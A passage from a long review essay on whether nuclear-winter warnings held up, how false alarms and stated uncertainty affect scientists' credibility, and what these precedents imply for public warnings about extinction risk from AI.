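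The committee proposed four wars for researchers to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The largest has about a fifth as many explosions as the TTAPS baseline. The committee also assumed that a country would use about half of its arsenal, whereas some earlier studies assumed it would use all of it. At a public briefing, members said that only the larger wars were likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to affect the whole world, and that the result of a smaller one was "context dependent", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

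Their main recommendation was coordinated comparisons, in which several groups run their models with the same inputs, as climate scientists do in CMIP. In one comparison, every group would use the same city and weather to calculate how much soot rises. In another, every group would use the same soot to calculate how much the planet cools. If the groups then disagreed, they would know which step to examine.

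Robock, Xia and Mian interpret the committee's work too confidently. They write that the question "is no longer whether nuclear war could produce severe environmental effects" but how to model them better. This is fair if "could" means only that such effects are possible. But the committee did not say which wars would cause them, and the three authors themselves name the behaviour of urban fires as a key unknown.

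### Do the conclusions follow the employer?

Andrew Ross, a doctoral student in history at Georgetown University, argues that scientists' conclusions about nuclear winter have followed their employers' interests. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories have a reason to play the danger down, because weapons for a first strike lose much of their value if Sagan was right that such a strike would be suicidal. He does not think the university scientists are politically neutral either.

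The contrast between Robock's group and Los Alamos fits this pattern. Los Alamos also shows how an institution can affect a result without anyone intending it. The laboratory was reluctant to simulate an attack on a foreign city, and the American suburb it chose instead had less fuel, which made a firestorm less likely.

Affiliation is a poor guide to what scientists conclude about nuclear winter. Ross lists Livermore with Los Alamos among the doubters, but in 1983 Livermore scientists found possible cooling of up to 30 °C, and in 2020 they found that fires in dense cities could have a global effect. Robock, Xia and Mian cite the 2020 study as support for their own results. Some of the harshest critics in the 1980s worked at universities, including Kerry Emanuel and George Rathjens at MIT, and Stephen Schneider, who helped bring the estimates down, worked at a civilian research centre.

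Ross's evidence about motives is also thin. He quotes a Los Alamos scientist, Manvendra Dubey, who told the Academies committee that the subject had implications for national security and that scientists should be "very even handed". Ross takes this to mean that Dubey prefers moderate estimates whatever the evidence, and suggests that scientists at the laboratories seek a first-strike posture. The quotation does not establish either claim. If Dubey did prefer moderate estimates for their own sake, he would clearly be erring on the side of least drama.

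Ross makes a better complaint when he says that the laboratories do not collaborate with university scientists, who learn of the laboratories' research from conferences and publications. Jehn adds that the Los Alamos data and code are hard to obtain, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. Critics of TTAPS made a similar complaint in the 1980s about its unpublished details. Whatever anyone's motives are, shared code and common test cases would let other scientists check the results.

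### New work in 2026

In April 2026 researchers at the University of Exeter published a simulation of a nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1 °C in the first year, with drops of around 5 °C in Russia and 4 °C in the United States, and the effects last about six years (University of Exeter, *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*). The researchers used a British climate model, so their results are a useful check on those from American models.

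The preprint *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* starts with 5 teragrams of soot already in the stratosphere, so it does not test the disputed steps, which are how much soot the fires would produce and how much would rise that high. Its supplement supports this amount with an estimate that the region, which is larger than France, contains 210 to 450 teragrams of fuel. If 2% of burned fuel became soot and all of it reached the stratosphere, the fires would have to burn 250 teragrams of fuel, more than the lower estimate for the entire region. A hundred Hiroshima-size fires would cover only about 0.2% of the region's area. Cities contain far more fuel for their area than the rest of the region, but 5 teragrams of soot still looks high for this war.

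Estimates of the soot from a large war differ even more. According to Pakistan Link, Kuo and colleagues' study of ozone loss assumes that a war between the United States and Russia would produce 16 teragrams of soot, about a ninth of the amount in Coupe's simulations.

The United Nations is preparing its first study of the subject since 1988. The General Assembly voted for it in December 2024. China was the only nuclear-armed country in favour, and the United States abstained. A panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war on climate, health, farming and the economy. In his review, an invited contribution to the panel's work, Jehn wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet organised a comparison of nuclear-winter models. He also wrote that estimates of how well cities burn varied so widely that they implied nuclear winter was anywhere from impossible to certain. In August,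 Robock, Xia and Mian reported that the main American agencies had no money for such research. The panel can compare the existing studies, but it probably cannot settle the argument about fires without new experiments and surveys of buildings.

### The claims of 1983

TTAPS was right about the basic physics. Every group that has used a modern climate model to simulate a large mass of soot high in the atmosphere has found that the Earth cools, including the group at Los Alamos. With 150 teragrams of soot, parts of the continents would freeze in summer, and famine would spread to countries that took no part in the war. TTAPS also understated how long such a winter would last, which would be years instead of months.

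Research since 2007 does not support several of the more dramatic claims. Sagan gave a threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, but in the newer studies cooling increases with the mass of soot and depends heavily on what burns. Paul Ehrlich's statement that a war of "any size" would be catastrophic in the long run is also wrong, since Livermore's scientists found no global cooling from 100 bombs when the fires had little fuel. The famine estimates do not support claims of human extinction either. Even if 6 billion people died, about 2 billion would survive, although the calculation leaves out some causes of death.

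Scientists still do not know whether a real war would put enough soot in the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. Sagan's argument that a first strike would be suicidal even without retaliation depends on the answer, and so does the 2007 warning about India and Pakistan. A war that burned many dense cities would be more dangerous than one fought mainly against missile silos, but neither side in the dispute has enough evidence to give a reliable probability. Hess thinks governments should assume the worst case until researchers know more. That may be wise given the stakes, but it does not mean the worst case is likely.

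## Whether alarm or caution costs scientists credibility

Schneider assumed that audiences, or at least editors, would lose interest in a warning full of doubts. Critics of failed predictions often assume that each one makes the public less willing to believe the next. Many scientists fear losing the public's trust if they take sides. Researchers have tested all three assumptions and mostly found modest effects.

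### Tornadoes and icy roads

Tornado warnings are useful for studying false alarms because so many of them are false. By the US National Weather Service's count, 75% of its tornado warnings in 2008 were false alarms, meaning that no tornado followed. The share varies across the country, and the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter used this variation in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) to study deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. Earlier researchers had found little evidence that false alarms matter, but Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people, other things being equal, in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas).

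This effect is serious but far from a complete loss of trust. The evidence is indirect, because Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not ask people whether they had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to forecast, or warnings that are worse in other ways.

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they will then miss more tornadoes unless their skill improves. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that American forecasters had raised their threshold for warning, so they missed more storms and gave residents less time to take cover. Simmons still saw merit in fewer false alarms.

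LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied false alarms under controlled conditions. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. They received advice from a computer, with more false alarms for some groups than others. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reported that there were 354 participants and described the effect of false alarms as moderate. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, and lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped more, as they then followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

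The participants risked only a small payment, and they found out at once whether each warning was right. But the experiment supports Roulston and Smith's advice that forecasters should publish probabilities, and it suggests that officials can worry too much about false alarms. Emergency managers may play down a flood or bushfire, or delay the warning, because they expect the public to tire of warnings (Mackie 2016, *'Deaf Ears'*), and the delay can itself lead to deaths.

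### Ranges and vaguer doubts

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) compared two ways scientists can express uncertainty, as a range of numbers or in words, in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure was somewhat uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global warming since 1880.

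The table combines the four experiments and gives the change in trust in standard deviations (*d*). By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The average person who read a range trusted the number about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of those who saw no range. The average person who read the vague sentence was at about the 29th percentile. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because readers should rely less on an uncertain figure. Trust in the source matters more to a scientist who wants people to listen next time, and the range hardly affected it.

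Small differences in wording also affected trust. Readers trusted a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000 about as much when the text gave a "range between 17,000 and 215,000" as when it gave no range. Their trust was about a third of a standard deviation lower when the text gave the same range as "116,000 (±99,000)".

The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website. Some readers of a real article saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, while others also saw a range of 3.7 to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, those who saw the range considered the figure less certain but trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist just as much. However, these readers had volunteered for a survey and already trusted the statisticians. The range added only a few words to the article, so lack of space is a poor reason to leave one out.

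Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, got a similar result with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range slightly reduced trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source. Earlier research was more mixed. In one study described in the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, about a third of the people thought discussing a range made the government seem less competent.

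All these ranges described present facts, but Lauren Howe and her colleagues tested a forecast on a representative sample of 1,174 Americans. *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that some people read that the sea would rise about 4 feet in the next hundred years, while others also read that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. The share who reported high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those who read the full range. Giving only the worst case did not raise trust. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe adds that people who saw the full range also considered sea-level rise a more serious problem.

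Half the participants also read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. This removed the benefit of the range. The share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the single figure.

These two numbers are imprecise. About 200 people saw each of the six versions of the message, so a simple comparison between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 10 points. It is safer to conclude that the storm statement cancelled the gain than that it did harm. The statement also contained more bad news, so some readers may have reacted to the added danger rather than to the admission that nobody could measure it.

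People therefore seem to react differently to a range than to an admission that the range may be wrong, and scientists who warn of catastrophe often need to give both. In 2007 the IPCC could honestly give a range for sea level rise only if it added that faster ice flow might push the rise above it. Audiences should respond well to Schneider's loaded dice, but Chris Russill objected that climate experts cannot offer odds that firm, and admitting this may reduce trust in them. The ranges in the experiments were also fairly narrow. Howe's highest figure was seven times her lowest, while Levi and Rothman's highest estimate of the smoke from a nuclear war was about 80 times their lowest, and nobody knows how audiences would react to a range that wide.

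Schneider's fear that expressing doubts loses the audience is therefore mostly wrong about numerical ranges and partly right about vague doubts. But people in the experiments were paid or invited to read a text, so the results do not show whether a television producer would keep a caveat or whether viewers would keep watching.

### Frightening messages

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, which tested whether fear moves people to act. The control group read a passage from a literary text. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs and the policies they supported, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. They could also plant up to eight real trees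 by doing a tedious number-checking task, one page per tree.

The frightening message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, the largest gain of any method, and it worked even on people who generally doubted climate change. But it reduced the number of trees people planted. It also lowered support for climate policies among those who started with low to moderate belief in climate change.

Tree planting may have fallen partly because the methods that reduced it also took the longest, leaving people with less patience for the task after more time spent reading. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, some of the decline remained. They suggest that frightened people may have thought a few trees would make no difference.

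The experiment compared a frightening message with a literary passage, so it shows the effect of that message relative to no climate message. It does not show whether scientists would do better to present the same facts calmly. The experiment also did not measure trust in scientists, so it is evidence about persuasion, not credibility. According to *Narratives of hope and concern?*, a study of how climate scientists communicate, there is less research on scientists' credibility when they express feelings than when they recommend policies.

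In a linked study, behavioural scientists tried to predict the American results. None of the groups tested predicted the effects on tree planting better than a simple rule such as "no method will work". A scientist who exaggerates because they believe fear will make people act is making a prediction that even specialists get wrong.

### Scientists who take sides

In 2014 John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues showed Americans a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. The study had 1,235 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. In some versions of the post Wilson only described new evidence, while in others he discussed several policies, called for action in general, or argued for a particular policy. One of Kotcher's co-authors reported in The Conversation that participants found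 Wilson just as credible when he called for limits on emissions from coal plants as when he presented evidence, and that he lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations.

The 2017 study was a mild test, because participants saw only a post promoting an interview and rated all the posts as more scientific than political. The result for nuclear power suggests that people object to particular policies more than to advocacy itself. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) followed this up by comparing scientists who gave only information with scientists who recommended controversial or uncontroversial solutions. A later review counts it among the studies in which advocacy did harm only when the policy was very specific or highly controversial.

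That review is part of *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), which also found that advocacy can increase credibility. In its experiment, 996 Dutch people read an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version a professor only explained the effects, while in the other he also told readers to get rid of their tiles. Readers found the second professor more credible overall, mainly because he seemed to care more about society, but they were no more likely to feel called to act. The second version also mentioned uncertainty and described the professor's own garden, so advocacy may not explain the whole difference. Garden tiles are also an uncontroversial topic, and the result may not hold for more divisive ones.

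Protesting puts a scientist's credibility at more risk than recommending a policy does. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, asked Americans to rate two environmental scientists, one of them an activist. In the first study, which had 491 participants, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants rated the activist as slightly less competent than the other scientist (*d* = 0.15), but agreed with the two scientists' messages about equally.

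In the second study, with 636 people, the activist was a scientist whom police had arrested for helping to block a railway line. Participants rated the credibility of this scientist's findings at 6.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.2 for a scientist who only did research and taught (*d* = 0.54). Trust in the whole research field was also lower (*d* = 0.25), so the protest would also affect colleagues who had never protested. The arrested scientist's average rating was still well above the middle of the scale.

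The wording probably made these differences larger. The activist in the first study said there was no strong divide between research and activism, which could worry a reader more than attendance at a rally. In the second study, readers learned that the other scientist "openly answers questions" and gives evidence-based information, but they learned nothing similar about the activist. Everyone also saw both scientists, which drew attention to the contrast.

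Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found no loss of credibility. They gave 2,856 Americans one of several versions of a news article about a climate protest, in which a scientist either took part in the protest, only endorsed it, or did not appear. The scientist's involvement did not affect trust in environmental scientists or increase support for the protesters' demand to stop offshore drilling. The evidence on trust in the scientist himself was weaker but, if anything, suggested that taking part increased it.

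The two results are compatible because Dablander and colleagues compared a protesting scientist with one who endorsed the protest, while Thürmer and colleagues used one who did neither as the comparison. Readers may already have lost some trust in the scientist who endorsed the protest. Many may also have missed the article's point, since only 29% of those who read about the scientist mentioned him when describing the article.

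Scientists who recommend a widely accepted policy have little reason to fear for their credibility with the public, though being arrested or recommending an unpopular policy may reduce it. Scientists also worry about what their colleagues think of them, according to *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists. Experiments on the public cannot show whether this worry is justified.

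### Audiences divided by politics

Political allegiance often affects trust more than anything a scientist says. In the protest experiment, party was the best predictor of every answer. Democrats trusted environmental scientists most and Republicans least. Conservatives also found Kotcher's Dr Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything.

The effect of stating uncertainty seems not to depend much on politics. Howe's results held for supporters of both parties. When van der Bles and colleagues used British migration figures, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but giving the figures as a range did not affect them differently from others.

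Public protest can further divide opinion of scientists. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey taken just before and after the March for Science, a series of American rallies in 2017. Liberals' opinion of scientists improved and conservatives' got worse. Looking only at the average can hide such changes, because if two groups of equal size move five points in opposite directions, the average stays the same.

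The people in these experiments also paid more attention than a normal audience. In the 63-country study, researchers excluded 29% of the 83,927 people who completed it, mostly for failing attention checks or a practice task. Most experiments measured reactions within minutes of a single message, while climate scientists have been warning the same public for decades. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026), a large American experiment, stated in April 2026 that there was still little evidence on how to strengthen that trust.

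### Adding trust to the cost-loss rule

The cost-loss rule, to act when the probability *p* is above *C*/*L*, leaves out any effect of a false alarm on later warnings. To include it, let *D* be the extra harm that one false alarm causes later, because fewer people respond when the danger is real. A warning now costs *C* in protection, plus *D* if nothing happens, and silence costs *L* if the disaster strikes. Warning is better on average when

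*C* + (1 − *p*)*D* < *pL*, which means *p* > (*C* + *D*)/(*L* + *D*).

Take *C* = 1 and *L* = 100 again, and suppose that later dangers will also do 100 units of harm if trust stays as it is. For the last column, suppose also that a missed warning damages trust as much as a false alarm does.

| Rise in later harm after one false alarm | Probability needed to justify a warning | The same, if missed warnings also damage trust |
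|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 17.5% | 15% |

Even a small loss of trust raises the threshold considerably. Counting the trust lost through missed warnings lowers it only slightly, because false alarms are much more common at such low probabilities. To bring the threshold back to 1%, a missed warning would have to damage trust 99 times as much as a false alarm. A missed catastrophe might damage it that much, but nobody has measured the effect.

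The tornado study does not give the effect of a single false alarm. Suppose that ten extra false alarms raised an area's share of false alarms by one standard deviation, and that this increased deaths by 20%. Each false alarm would then add about 2% to later harm, and the threshold for warning would be 2.9%. The critics are partly right, because scientists who ignored this effect would warn too often. But warning at that threshold would still be the right decision, even though 97 of every 100 such warnings would be false alarms.

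The result depends on how large the later dangers are. Sagan's warning about the Kuwait oil fires risked his credibility on nuclear war, a much greater danger. If the later harm is 1,000 units instead of 100, and one false alarm raises it by 10%, the threshold for the smaller warning is about 50%. When someone warns of the greatest danger, a false alarm adds less to later harm. If the later harm is only 10 units, the same 10% rise gives a threshold of 2%.

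It is hard to say which row of the table fits a warning about a catastrophe that can happen only once. People learn within hours whether a tornado has struck, but they may wait decades to find out whether an ice sheet is collapsing, and by then many will have forgotten who said what. But opponents can keep reminding people of a failed warning, as newspapers did after the Arctic ozone hole did not appear in 1992.

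Scientists can reduce the damage from a false alarm by the way they word a warning. In the road-salting experiment, people followed advice more often when they also saw the probability. If stating a probability cut the effect of a false alarm from 10% to 5%, the threshold for issuing a warning would fall from 10% to 5.7%. A scientist who puts the danger at 7% and worries about a false alarm should then publish that figure.

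## What the two precedents imply for warnings about AI

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), did publish a figure. He put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He was supporting his colleague Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took Hubinger's statement as either a gaffe or an attempt to market Anthropic through fear, weeks before its planned stock-market listing.

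### Do AI researchers say less than they believe?

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes much the same complaint about people who worry about AI as Hansen made about glaciologists. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start within three years.

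People tell Soares that he is trying to escape "a taboo tradeoff between honesty and effectiveness", much like Schneider's double ethical bind. He answers that blunt warnings work. His main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The two approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But few of the celebrities they emailed replied, most people who work in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. The endorsements show that some influential people will listen to a blunt warning, but not how a typical audience would react.

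Soares also disagreed with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The friend thought a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry, because nobody who expected extinction would ask for so little. He admits the outcome is consistent with both views.

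Surveys are a better test of reticence, since researchers have less reason to hold back in them. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* reports on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggests that most are not worried about an existential threat. They are therefore probably silent because they honestly disagree with the warnings. Soares may still be right about the smaller group who fear extinction but talk to politicians about lesser dangers. Doubters can feel pressure too. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, written by an artist for Tech Policy Press, describes policy discussions in which people who raise doubts about AI's power apologise for sounding like sceptics.

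Some readers who agreed with Soares about candour objected to his tone. One pointed out that a speaker who does not expect everyone to die can say plainly that the risk is real and that society should do more about it. Another was annoyed by people who treat a disputed claim as obvious. Soares replied that he did not want anyone to pretend to be more certain than they were.

### Hoaxes, sales pitches and paid doubt

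President Trump put fear of AI on his list of "hoaxes", alongside climate change, according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. His adviser David Sacks blames the fear on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, compares it to Covid instead. The comparison with climate change does not help Trump's case, because projections of global temperature have been about right on average. A better precedent for critics of AI warnings would be RCP8.5, a worst-case emissions scenario that some researchers presented as the expected one. Researchers who present the worst outcome from AI as the expected one repeat that mistake, even if that outcome is possible.

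The science writer Philip Ball thinks the AI industry itself spread the story that its products could destroy humanity. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that journalists seldom ask where the probabilities come from and assume that the people who build AI must know best. This is a fair complaint about Hubinger's 10%. Neither climate scientists nor the TTAPS authors sold what they warned about, but an AI company may gain customers and investors if people think its technology is immensely powerful.

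But many of the people who warn about AI have no such interest. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Alan Robock, who led the 2007 nuclear-winter study, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. They don't sell AI, though they aren't experts on it either. Trump asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. He meant this as an attack on the warnings, but it is also a good objection to the theory that they are marketing.

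Climate change has also made people worry about the opposite abuse, in which companies pay to spread doubt and avoid regulation, as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did. AI companies have the money and a motive to do the same. In 2018, however, sceptics about superintelligence were not running advertising campaigns, and most argued politely in journals. The comparison is also weak because ExxonMobil cast doubt on climate change in public while its own scientists confirmed it, whereas at Anthropic a senior scientist announced the danger himself.

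Sceptics can have honest reasons too. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), by an AI researcher, says that after several waves of hype came to nothing, by 2012 most of the field had stopped asking what would happen if it succeeded. When outsiders raised the danger, researchers dismissed it as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments. Such scepticism can arise without industry funding, and it resembles the geologists' distrust of catastrophes.

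### Did the nuclear-winter warning work?

People who want scientists to speak out can point to Carl Sagan. NTI's *When the People’s Astronomer Risked his Reputation* credits his *Parade* article, which reached 10 million Americans, with changing the debate about whether anyone could win a nuclear war. Smithsonian Magazine reports that when Mikhail Gorbachev met Ronald Reagan in 1988, he named Sagan as a major influence on ending proliferation. Drawing on earlier warnings of global catastrophe, Beard and Bronson (2023) recommend that people who study such risks today repeat their main messages, model extreme scenarios and put their findings in the public domain.

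A compliment at a summit is weak evidence of what caused the arms cuts, and most American hawks and doves used nuclear winter to support policies they already favoured. Sagan's request was also easier to grant, because neither superpower wanted to fight the war he described, and a government could give up warheads without losing much that was useful. People who warn about superintelligence are asking companies to delay a product from which they expect enormous profits. Better models also did not support the most famous temperature estimate of 1983, so an AI researcher who copies Sagan's publicity should expect critics to examine every number.

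CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* uses nuclear winter differently, arguing that AI is less like a nuclear attack than like the slow, uncertain disruption that would follow one. Its examples of AI's effects are disinformation and political polarisation. The comparison is a useful warning against treating catastrophe as all or nothing, but it does not answer Hubinger, who fears losing control of AI rather than a gradual decline in public debate.

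### An IPCC for AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Guardian* in 2023 that governments took too long to coordinate their response to climate change, and that "we can't afford the same delay with AI". In the interview, which Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* quotes, he suggested starting with something like the IPCC. But emissions went on rising for decades after the IPCC was set up in 1988, which shows that governments can receive a scientific assessment of a danger and still not act on it.

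The closest equivalent to the IPCC for AI is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The IPCC inspired the report, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, but the experts who write the report have "full discretion" over its content. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the report's summary is not approved line by line by governments.

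This protects the authors from diplomats, but governments may feel less bound by the result. The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 report and then declined to sign it. Line-by-line approval might not have helped, since the United States is also leaving the IPCC, which uses it. Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought the early project had achieved a lot quickly but had a narrow scope and limited participation. The United Nations has since set up a broader scientific panel, also co-chaired by Bengio, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Mila.

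These bodies could lean toward understatement, as Brysse and colleagues suspect climate assessments do, because their members still have to agree. How they reach agreement could matter even more than it does for sea level. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 99%. The average is 23%. If the group drops the highest and lowest figures, the average is about 5%, and if it insists on a number that everyone accepts, it will publish nothing. Readers would learn more from a list of all five estimates, with the reasons for each, than from any of these results.

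Scientific warnings are not always cautious, since Galiani and colleagues found that the IPCC's policy summaries lean toward the severe end of the evidence. Researchers could check the AI reports in the same way.

Delay is probably a greater risk than timid drafting. The first full AI report came out in January 2025 and the next in February 2026. Over roughly the same period, the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, rose from 2% to about 41%. Authors who wait for published studies will describe systems that are already out of date, much as the IPCC's 2007 authors had models that did not match the latest ice measurements. An article from The Ethics Centre proposes an assessment every six months.

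### Which way have AI forecasts erred?

A 2022 tournament collected forecasts about threats to humanity from 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that AI systems reached by mid-2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
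|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen, and the experts' forecasts about 1 in 500. The results were not independent, because anything that speeds up AI in general makes all four more likely, but both groups still clearly expected slower progress. They overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was and far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air.

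People who already expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 forecasters, half of whom thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. They overestimated scores on a test of fixing software (88% forecast, 81% actual) and underestimated them on a test of cybersecurity skills (62% forecast, 82% actual). They predicted that three leading companies would have annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was about $30 billion.

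The most dramatic forecast, *AI 2027* (2025), was a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, later found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the quantities it could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

In 2026 a panel of experts forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best model could manage 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a new model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. That was slightly below the forecast, with more than seven months of the year remaining.

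Expert forecasts of when AI will match humans also moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years, according to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*. Definitions vary, and the expert panel's median for a demanding definition was still 2050. But if forecasters keep revising in the same direction, they are probably responding too slowly to new evidence. In the 1960s AI researchers made the opposite mistake and promised far too much, so the direction of the error depends on the period, as it does for climate projections.

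The recent underestimates of AI capability do not look like reticence, because forecasters who know they will be scored gain little by sounding calmer than they are. In testing climate projections, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues separated mistakes about emissions from mistakes about how much the planet warms in response. AI capability corresponds roughly to emissions, and the harm a given capability causes to the warming. Forecasters have often underestimated capability, but they have far less evidence about the harm.

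A study reported by the Forecasting Research Institute found that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. It also found that in early 2025 AI had crossed one important threshold that most of the experts had not expected until 2030. But the estimate of two to five times is an expert judgement, and in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a global catastrophe was. A good record of predicting benchmark results is therefore not yet a reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk.

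### Ten per cent of what?

TTAPS multiplied five numbers to estimate the smoke from a war, and critics could dispute each one. AI researchers have no agreed calculation of this kind. The researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another leading AI scientist, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, so two people who both give 10% may be predicting different outcomes.

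Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part in a survey that asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it was still important to know whether most researchers were concerned. Both have a point, since the survey measures opinion and misleads only readers who treat it as a measurement of the danger. Schneider's advice to say whether a probability is subjective, and what it is based on, is even more useful for AI than it was for climate change.

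Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on their book's website, that the lack of consensus is a sign of an immature field. That immaturity is a good reason not to find the disagreement reassuring, but it is also a reason to doubt the confidence of their book's title.

AI researchers can publish forecasts of capabilities and smaller harms and have them checked within months, whereas climate scientists may wait decades for a result. Rode and Fischbeck recommended such short-term forecasts for climate. But these forecasts cannot test whether AI will cause human extinction. Nobody would be left to check the result if it did, and surviving the decade would be only weak evidence against a high estimate of the risk. Suppose someone gives equal credence to Hubinger's figure, taken as exactly 10%, and to a critic's figure of 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade,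 that person should lower their credence in Hubinger's figure only from 50% to 47%.

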